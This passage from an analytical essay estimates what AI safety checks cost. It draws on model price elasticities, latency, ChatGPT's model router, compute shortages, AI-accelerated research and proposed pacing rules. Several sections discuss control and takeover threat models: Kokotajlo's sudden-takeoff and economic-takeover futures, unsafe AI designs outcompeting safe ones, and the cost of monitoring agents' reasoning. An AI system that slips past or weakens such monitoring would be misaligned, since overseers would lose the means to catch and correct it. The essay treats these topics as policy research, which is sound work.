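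### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, a sale on OpenRouter provided a cleaner test, because the price of some models fell while their quality stayed the same. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on July 9 in three sizes, Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes the sale, which halved the prices of Terra and Luna from July 27 to August 14. Three days into the sale, OpenAI also cut its own prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Luna's price fell by about 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, that OpenAI credited efficiency gains, and that the company was under pressure from cheap Chinese models. For the rest of the sale, Luna cost about a tenth of its launch price and Terra 40 percent.

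Sol's price did not change, so its growth shows roughly what would have happened without a discount. Dividing the growth of the other two by Sol's and applying the formula gives an elasticity for each:

| Model | Price, compared with launch | Daily tokens, compared with before the sale | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 1.8 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.11 times | – |

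Luna's elasticity matches the estimate from rival sellers of open models, and Terra's is higher. When elasticity is above 1, a price cut raises total spending, which economists call the Jevons paradox. After the price cuts, customers spent about 1.4 times as much per day on Luna and more than twice as much on Terra.

Terra and Luna together rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Most of that gain came from rival companies, which lost 5.3 percentage points of share, while OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. Use of Sol also jumped immediately when OpenRouter halved its price on August 17.

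These elasticities may still be too high for an ordinary price change. The models were less than three weeks old, so developers were still deciding what to use, and a temporary sale encourages people to test early. Buyers may also respond differently to a 90 percent cut than to the much smaller price increases most filters would cause.

The end of the sale is more informative about price rises. When OpenRouter's half-price offer expired, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled in a day, although OpenAI's own cuts stayed in force. At an elasticity of 1.1, use would have fallen by more than half, but customers used 38 percent more tokens per day over the next six days than they had on average during the sale. Only 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the models used them in those six days, but those who stayed were much larger than the typical customer.

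Six days is a short time, and use may have been rising towards the end of the sale anyway. But the result fits the idea that developers who have built a product on a model don't drop it as soon as its price rises. A company that adds a filter to an established service may lose few existing customers at first, but then have trouble attracting new ones, who compare prices before they build anything.

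### How many customers a safety measure would lose

The formula turns a safety measure's running-cost overhead into an estimate of lost use. The table assumes the seller raises its price by the same percentage as its costs. The column for an elasticity of 0.5 illustrates what might happen if every seller had to raise its price together.

| Overhead passed on to customers | Loss of use at 0.5 | At 1.1 | At 1.8 |
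|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Anthropic's newer filters) | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% (Leike's example) | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 23.7% (Anthropic's first filters) | 10% | 21% | 32% |
| 57% (the checker in the opening example) | 20% | 39% | 56% |
| 100% (a check that costs as much as the answer) | 29% | 53% | 71% |

On these figures, a company that raised its prices by Leike's 10 percent would lose between a tenth and a sixth of its business if its rivals did not raise theirs, which is serious but far from a collapse. Given the uncertainty in Demirer and colleagues' estimate, the loss from the first filters could be anywhere from 14 to 27 percent.

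At an elasticity of 1.1, a 23.7 percent price rise would reduce customers' total spending by only about 2 percent, but they would get a fifth fewer answers.

A seller with a healthy margin can cover a rise in running cost with a smaller percentage rise in price. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to produce and sells for 2 cents. The filters add 0.237 cents, which is 12 percent of the price, and passing that on would cut use by about 12 percent. The seller would still make 1 cent on each answer, so its profit would also fall by about 12 percent. If it kept the old price and paid for the filters itself, its profit would fall by 24 percent, so on these assumptions it does better to pass the cost on.

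Companies may not pass the cost of a new filter on to users straight away. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025, sellers of closed models rarely changed a model's price after its launch. Weighted by use, prices changed in about 1 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. A company that followed this pattern would pay for the filter out of its margin until it released its next model.

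Other price changes can be larger than the cost of a filter. After OpenAI's 20 percent cut, Terra with a 23.7 percent overhead would have cost about 1 percent less than it did without the overhead three weeks earlier. A developer whose costs are falling that fast can add a safeguard without raising any customer's bill, but it gives up the chance to undercut its rivals. Prices can also rise by large amounts, and the programmer Simon Willison noted in late 2026 that Google had scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on December 1.

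### What people pay to avoid waiting

Buyers can see a higher price before they choose a model, but they notice the delay from a safety measure only when they use the model. The amount people pay to avoid delay is one way to judge how much it matters.

A study by He and colleagues compared the price and speed of companies that ran the same open model. In all 21 combinations of model and test, the more expensive companies tended to be faster. The typical rank correlation between price and response time was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every increase in price came with a shorter wait. Price had almost no relation to accuracy or to how often the service was available.

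They also calculated how much a time limit raises the price. A buyer looking for the cheapest seller with accurate answers pays 19 percent more if the response must arrive within 10 seconds. With a limit of 1 second, the buyer pays 162 percent more, and in half of the cases no seller is both accurate and fast enough. Demirer and colleagues found that more expensive sellers write faster, but did not find that they start sooner, so buyers may be paying mainly for the speed of the whole answer.

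OpenAI charges more for faster service. A notice of new prices from LLM Gateway, a company that resells access to models, lists a "flex" service at half of OpenAI's normal rates and a "priority" service at double, so one customer can pay four times as much as another for the same model. Priority customers pay 100 percent more than the normal rate only to save time, and that increase is larger than the one the checker would add.

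McDougall and Sankaralingam's theory explains why buyers differ so much. In their model, the value of an answer depends on the slack, which is the difference between the longest wait the buyer can tolerate and the actual wait:

value ∝ (longest tolerable wait − actual wait)<sup>*γ*</sup>

The exponent *γ* measures how much the buyer cares about time. In the opening example, the assistant without the checker finishes in 10.5 seconds and the one with it finishes in 13. With *γ* = 0.2, a buyer who can wait at most 15 seconds loses 15 percent of the answer's value by choosing the assistant with the checker. A buyer who can wait a minute loses 1 percent, and one who needs the answer within 12 seconds can't use that assistant.

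According to McDougall and Sankaralingam, a seller who offers both a fast, expensive service and a slow, cheap one can let buyers choose according to how much speed matters to them. In their simulations, this worked in 83 percent of 105 set-ups and earned up to 66 percent more profit than a single service, mostly where hardware was a large part of the cost. A seller could offer a safety check in the same way, but then customers in a hurry would skip it.

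Demirer and colleagues also estimated how use changes with the wait for the first token. In their strictest comparison the elasticity is 0.13, so a seller whose first token takes twice as long sells about 9 percent less. A filter that adds 90 milliseconds to a half-second wait would reduce use by about 2 percent, and a 4-millisecond probe would reduce it by about a tenth of a percent. The checker, which makes the wait 26 times as long, would reduce use by about 35 percent. That last figure extrapolates far beyond most of the data, since only 14 percent of sellers were more than five times slower than the fastest.

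The estimate of 0.13 may also be too low. Demirer and colleagues found that sellers that generate text faster seemed to sell slightly less, which they attribute to congestion, since having many customers slows a seller down. If congestion also lengthens the wait for the first token, the most popular sellers will tend to have longer waits, which hides some of the sales lost to slowness.

### The ChatGPT router

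People who use ChatGPT free or for a flat fee experience extra computing only as a longer wait. In August 2025 OpenAI began deciding for them when that wait was worthwhile.

That month OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT together with a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question. Fortune (2025) describes it as switching to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. Until then, users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu, and few did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said soon after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers.

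In September OpenAI also began using the router for safety, which made users wait longer for some replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that messages on sensitive or emotional subjects might go to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The switch applied to one message at a time.

OpenAI soon moved these messages to a faster model. Its *Model Release Notes* for October 3 state that the updated fast model, GPT-5 Instant, did as well as the reasoning model on such conversations. The router would therefore send them to Instant, partly to get help to people in distress more quickly.

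On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, a $5 plan sold in some countries. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes OpenAI as saying the change would "maximize choice". These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose reasoning from a menu, while subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching.

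According to its release notes, OpenAI stopped sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models two months before the December change that The Decoder and Gizmodo both describe as the end of the safety routing. OpenAI justified ending the routing by citing the fast model's better safety results. If the fast model was as good as the reasoning models, users lost nothing. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning rarely changes whether a model refuses, which makes this more plausible, although they studied harmful requests, not people in distress.

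It is less clear why OpenAI withdrew the router. The Decoder cites a *WIRED* report in which one unnamed person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told *WIRED* that, judging by their feedback, free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The unnamed person's account is the clearest evidence that waiting drives users away, but it is a single account, and The Decoder gives no figure for the fall in users.

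Saving money is another plausible reason for the change. If reasoning lengthened answers as much as it does in OpenAI's programming guide, going from 1 reasoning answer in 100 to 7 in 100 would add about 36 percent to the average answer's output tokens, and free users pay nothing for them. This is only a rough illustration, because Altman's percentages may not be shares of answers. Gizmodo presents the change mainly as a way to save money and suggests that OpenAI expected many free users not to notice.

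Some users also disliked GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to speed. Gizmodo describes a revolt by regular users, who complained that the new ChatGPT had lost its personality and that a program was choosing the model for them. The daily figures would count people who quit for these reasons together with people who quit because they were tired of waiting.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 help separate these explanations. In January it shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning version because "we observed users prefer faster responses", and in February it shortened it again after testing. These users had chosen a reasoning model, so neither the router nor an unwanted switch can explain their preference. OpenAI says it is still running experiments that weigh answer quality against speed, but its release notes don't include how much use changed with each extra second. Shorter thinking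 also saves OpenAI money, so these changes fit the cost explanation too.

A better test of the cost explanation came in August. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price it had just cut by 80 percent, would become the standard model for free and Go users. They would get unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. OpenAI had told *WIRED* that automatic reasoning might return for free users when the technology improved, but even after the price cut it left users to choose when to use reasoning. The button may cost OpenAI little, though, if as few people press it as chose reasoning from the menu before the router was introduced.

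In September OpenAI ended automatic switching for paying Plus and Pro subscribers too. In the autumn, ChatGPT Business still added reasoning automatically unless the user turned the setting off. The changes suggest that many users want fast answers and want to choose when to wait, and that cost was also a factor. None of the evidence shows how many people would leave over a given delay.

ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes, which is the one exception to the September change. OpenAI will therefore still impose slower answers in a small share of conversations, though it decided not to do so to improve ordinary answers.

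The assistant with the checker would probably protect very few people if users had to choose it from a menu. Before the router, fewer than 1 percent of free users' questions or sessions involved a reasoning model, and many people did not know that ChatGPT contained several models.

In October OpenAI tried to shorten the wait by letting GPT-6 begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to it later. This suits reasoning that improves an answer, since the user can start reading early. But if a check has to approve the whole draft first, the user can't see any of it early, and people used to immediate text may find that delay harder to accept.

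### Who will pay more and who will wait

Customers' willingness to pay depends heavily on the work. Demirer and colleagues compared uses of AI on OpenRouter between early November and early December 2025, with the ability of the models on a scale where the best scored just above 0.7:

| Use | Average ability of the models chosen | Average price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 | among the higher prices |
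| Search engine optimisation | – | $1.40 |
| Translation | 0.32 | $0.17 |
| Legal work | – | $0.16 |

Programmers, who account for almost half of OpenRouter's tokens, pay for strong models, while people who translate text choose weak, cheap ones. For many uses the best models did not seem worth their price, and nine tenths of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower.

The legal figure is a reason not to assume that people pay more when mistakes are serious. Lawyers' clients can lose a great deal from a bad answer, yet customers in the legal category paid about a ninth as much as those trying to move a website up the search results. A low price may make sense if these customers choose models for bulk work on long documents.

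Delay is easiest to accept when the user doesn't need the result right away. OpenAI's Codex Cloud, a service for programming tasks, keeps working while the user's computer is asleep. If the checker lengthened every step of a two-hour task by the same proportion as it lengthened the opening answer, the task would take about half an hour longer. Someone who left it running overnight wouldn't notice, but a programmer who needed the result before starting the next task would. OpenAI now sells a $500-a-month plan that includes a faster service for GPT-6 Astra, so some people who use agents will pay a lot for speed.

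Buyers also wait when they need a reliable answer. When OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, it recommended the model for hard questions where reliability matters more than speed and "waiting a few minutes is worth the ...". OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra, which carries out long tasks as an agent, for signs that the model has misunderstood its instructions, and may pause or stop a conversation so that the user can review it. Such an interruption would be hard to justify in casual chat, but an agent with access to someone's files can do damage if it continues after a misunderstanding.

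Spoken conversation leaves the least time for a check. OpenAI's voice models listen and speak at the same time, and they use short phrases to tell the user when they are searching, because silence sounds like a failure. A filter that scores each word as the model produces it could work in conversation, but the assistant with the checker would leave the user in silence for 13 seconds.

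## In which contests running cost decides the outcome

A safety check that drives away a fifth of a company's customers reduces its revenue, but whether the company also loses influence over advanced AI depends on the kind of contest it is in. Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 essay for AI Impacts partly to work out when safe systems would lose to unsafe ones. He calls a contest a cost competition if being cheap helps win it, and defines performance and date competitions in the same way. Most contests are all three to some degree. He describes three possible futures in which the mixture differs, but does not claim they are the most likely.

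### Three futures

In a sudden takeoff, which Kokotajlo calls FOOM, a system reaches a level of ability where it quickly becomes far more capable and far cheaper. The gains stay inside one lab and are large enough to give the lab's side control over the future, so the first lab to reach that level wins. In Kokotajlo's example, a project loses because its system takes 100 days longer to build than its rival's, even though the system is twice as capable and half the price. If the assistant with the checker were the system that took off, it would win by being ready a day early, even though each answer costs 57 percent more. Its makers could probably cover the extra cost, because Kokotajlo expects the first project with such a system to attract huge investment, perhaps through a government takeover, before it has used the AI for anything.

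In a gradual economic takeover, growth speeds up over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy, but nobody holds most of the power. The values of the most successful agents shape the future, and the most successful designs have the best combination of ability and cost. Running cost matters most in this future because even a small difference adds up over decades.

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but a simple model illustrates the effect. Suppose a safe and an unsafe design do equally good work and each start with half of the market. Once a year, their owners spend everything the agents have earned on running more agents of the same design. If the safe design costs a fraction *r* more to run, then

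safe design's share after *n* years = 1 / (1 + (1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

After 20 years, the safe design has 45 percent of the market if its overhead is 1 percent, 13 percent if its overhead is 10 percent, and almost none if its overhead is 57 percent. The price elasticities measured on OpenRouter describe a one-time loss of customers after a price rise, whereas here the loss repeats every year. Real owners would behave less mechanically, and some buyers would pay extra for safety.

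Kokotajlo worried that this reasoning counts against any plan for safe AI to compete with unsafe AI, because some unsafe system will always save money by cutting ethical corners. He thought the savings might be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would make them decisive. Anthropic's 1 percent overhead for filters supports this view where the danger is a few kinds of misuse. A system that ran a debate before every answer could not compete in this future. Kokotajlo thought that training the best available systems to have human values would suit this future, since developers would have time to get the training right and would sacrifice little in cost or performance afterwards.

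The last of Kokotajlo's futures is a "final conflict", in which several powerful factions spend almost a decade on propaganda and on building and breaking alliances. Clever strategy counts for more than wealth, so each faction needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, and a low price matters much less. The three-round debate in the earlier example costs about 25 cents, and a faction could afford to spend a thousand times that on an important question and wait half a minute for the result. If longer reasoning or a second opinion improves the advice, the extra computing even helps the faction win. Running cost still has some effect, because the factions' AI systems also compete for popularity in the wider economy. Kokotajlo thinks all three kinds of competitiveness matter moderately in this future.

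### AI that does safety research

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that an AI system that researches alignment can bear a much larger overhead than a commercial product because it has no customers to lose.

Suppose the research needed to align each new generation of AI would cost 1 percent of the new model's development cost if an AI did it with no safety overhead. A tax of 1,000 percent adds ten times that amount, so the research costs 11 percent. The developer's total bill rises by about a tenth, from 101 to 111 percent of the model's development cost. The same tax would raise the price of an answer in the opening example from 2.8 to 30.8 cents. Leike thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold cost could be acceptable for alignment research, although at a hundredfold the research would cost as much as developing the model itself.

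The argument holds only if the tax does not rise much from one generation to the next. If the safe researchers always cost 11 times as much to run as unsafe ones, the research costs 11 percent as much as developing the model every time. If the multiple doubles with each generation, that share goes from 11 percent to 22, 44 and 88, and in the fifth generation the research costs more than developing the model.

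Leike also considers the case where a fixed amount of research would solve the alignment problem for good. The alignment tax then matters only if it pushes the total cost above what humanity could raise in time. Suppose the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and $11 billion with it. The tax wouldn't matter if humanity could raise $50 billion, but it would prevent a solution if humanity could raise only $10 billion.

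The 1 percent was Leike's assumption, and actual spending may be higher. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research computing during one week of July 2026. If all of that work needed 11 times as much computing, it would grow from 6 units to 66 while everything else stayed at 94, and the total would rise by 60 percent. This overstates the problem, because safety work presumably includes experiments that need the same computing whoever runs them. The two percentages also measure different things, since Leike was counting the cost of developing one model. Still, the same increase can be much harder to bear when safety work starts at 6 percent of the total instead of 1 percent.

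Leike does not show the same tolerance for delay. He writes that if alignment research cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's abilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very difficult to coordinate.

### A fixed stock of chips

Leike's sum assumes that a developer can buy the extra computing, which was often difficult in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, despite record spending. A month later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the price of a GPU hour had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

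When a developer can't get more chips, an overhead reduces the number of AI workers:

number of AI workers = computing available / (computing per worker × (1 + *r*))

Doubling the running cost halves the number.

The stock of chips can grow substantially over a year or more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2023.

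If two developers have the same chips and both quadruple them every year, the one with a running-cost overhead of *r* stays log(1 + *r*) / log 4 years behind its rival in number of AI workers.

| Safeguard on every AI worker | Overhead | Workers, compared with the rival | Time behind the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer filters | 1% | 99% | 3 days |
| Anthropic's first filters | 23.7% | 81% | 8 weeks |
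| The checker in the opening example | 57% | 64% | 4 months |
| A check that costs as much as the work | 100% | 50% | 6 months |
| A three-round debate | 800% | 11% | 19 months |

In Kokotajlo's example, a 100-day delay loses the race, which corresponds to an overhead of about 46 percent. The delay from a given overhead grows if chips become harder to get. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's AI computing and expand a third faster than everyone else. Within five years they would use about 80 percent of it, and could then grow little faster than the total. If the total triples every year, a doubled running cost puts a developer nearly eight months behind instead of six.

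### How much of the research AI does

A developer that is short of AI workers loses its lead only if those workers speed up development of the next model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether they did so at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

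Outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how productive AI workers would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, methods improve with the square root of labour, so labour would have to rise about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten, because each new improvement is harder to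 find than the last, and calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

On these numbers, AI already does work that a developer would badly miss. How badly depends on the balance between labour and experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that weights them slightly differently:

speed of progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing for experiments<sup>0.45</sup>

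If AI supplies nearly all of the labour, halving the number of AI workers slows progress by 32 percent. The 57 percent overhead slows it by 22 percent, and a 1 percent overhead slows it by about half a percent.

The developer may be able to limit the slowdown by moving chips from experiments to agents. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing in the same week of July. If this is roughly the computing needed to run the agents, a developer could double their running cost and keep them all by cutting the computing for everything else from 88 to 76 percent. Under Tadepalli's formula, progress would slow by only 6 percent. A developer has less room to do this as agents take up a larger share of its computing.

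The formula also treats ten workers as equivalent to one who works ten times as fast. Cotra argues that the two are very different, and that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this acceleration by hiring any number of people. If so, a safeguard that slows every agent does more harm than one that uses the same amount of computing but runs alongside them. That favours monitoring an agent's reasoning as the agent produces it over holding a debate.

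A shortage of human attention may also limit research more than a shortage of chips does. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A check that halved this output but removed most of the mistakes could increase the amount of useful work people get from their agents.

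Economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon chips will become the limit on AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubled pace as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing would stop AI from speeding up research, but still thinks a shortage could slow progress later. METR found no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration so far to computing, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. Counting that computing puts AI's own share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

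Kokotajlo's 2020 expectation that operating costs would matter little is harder to apply when AI workers help create the next system, because the cost of running them is part of the cost of creating it. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A safeguard on the agents Anthropic uses for R&D would therefore add to the larger part of the bill, which also determines when the next model is ready.

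Kokotajlo's expectation still looks right for safeguards that delay a developer by only a few days, since so short a delay rarely decides a race. It looks wrong for a full debate over every step of the research, which could put a developer more than a year behind in AI workers. Even in a sudden takeoff, where the outcome depends entirely on timing, a safeguard with a high running cost could lose a developer the race by slowing the research that leads up to the takeoff.

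### Who pays when everyone has to

Leike wrote that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces standards for all of them. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 and became more widely used, although Leike notes that they differed in other ways too.

A rule that binds every developer removes this disadvantage. If each has to run a check that costs as much as the work, each has half as many AI workers, and none falls behind. Each company would also lose fewer customers than if it alone had raised its price.

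By late 2026, several researchers had proposed common limits on AI development, mostly on the computing that makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting this computing through legislation or voluntary commitments. They want a definition that leaves companies free to use their other computing for safety. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each lab commit not to cross certain limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is eager to collaborate but sees drawbacks in Pachocki's main measure, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure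 leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and the computing a model uses for each answer.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, come closest to putting a number on what safeguards cost. They want AI companies to log all their computing, publish how they divide it, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. The disclosure would start in the safety frameworks companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move to financial reports or a regulation with real penalties. Their example disclosure lists classifiers that watch for misuse separately, at 4 percent of all computing. Serving customers takes 19 percent, so the classifiers add about a fifth to the cost of serving. That is close to the peak OpenAI has reported and far above Anthropic's 1 percent.

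The 4 percent is only an illustration, and Dean and Larsen's plan does not require anyone to run a classifier. It would make safeguards visible and, if a cap on research followed, cheaper for the companies that run them. In their example of a company that has slowed down, research on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of computing, and serving customers rises to 51 percent. Chips that a company is not allowed to use for that research are worth less to it, so it gives up less by using them for checks.

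Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities work would favour some safeguards over others, because it includes any computing that makes models more capable, even if that computing also improves safety. A research agent that reasons for longer so that people can follow its work would use up more of the allowance, since the same tokens are used to do the research. A separate monitor that reads those tokens would probably not count towards the allowance.

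Auditors might not notice if a company cut back on safeguards. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the error is larger than the entire allocation for safeguards.

None of these rules would bind a developer outside them. Suppose the developers under a common rule have to double their running costs, and an outsider is six months behind them in chips. If chip supplies quadruple every year, the outsider already has as many AI workers as they do. The cap in Dean and Larsen's example would set the insiders back much more, since it takes away over two thirds of their computing for capabilities research.

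Outsiders also include companies, such as Fireworks, that run models other people have trained. A rule for developers might require Moonshot to build a filter for Kimi K3, but it would not make Fireworks switch the filter on. To cover Fireworks, the rule would have to apply to everyone who sells a model's answers. It would still miss a customer who downloads the model and runs it on rented chips without the filter, saving the filter's whole running cost.
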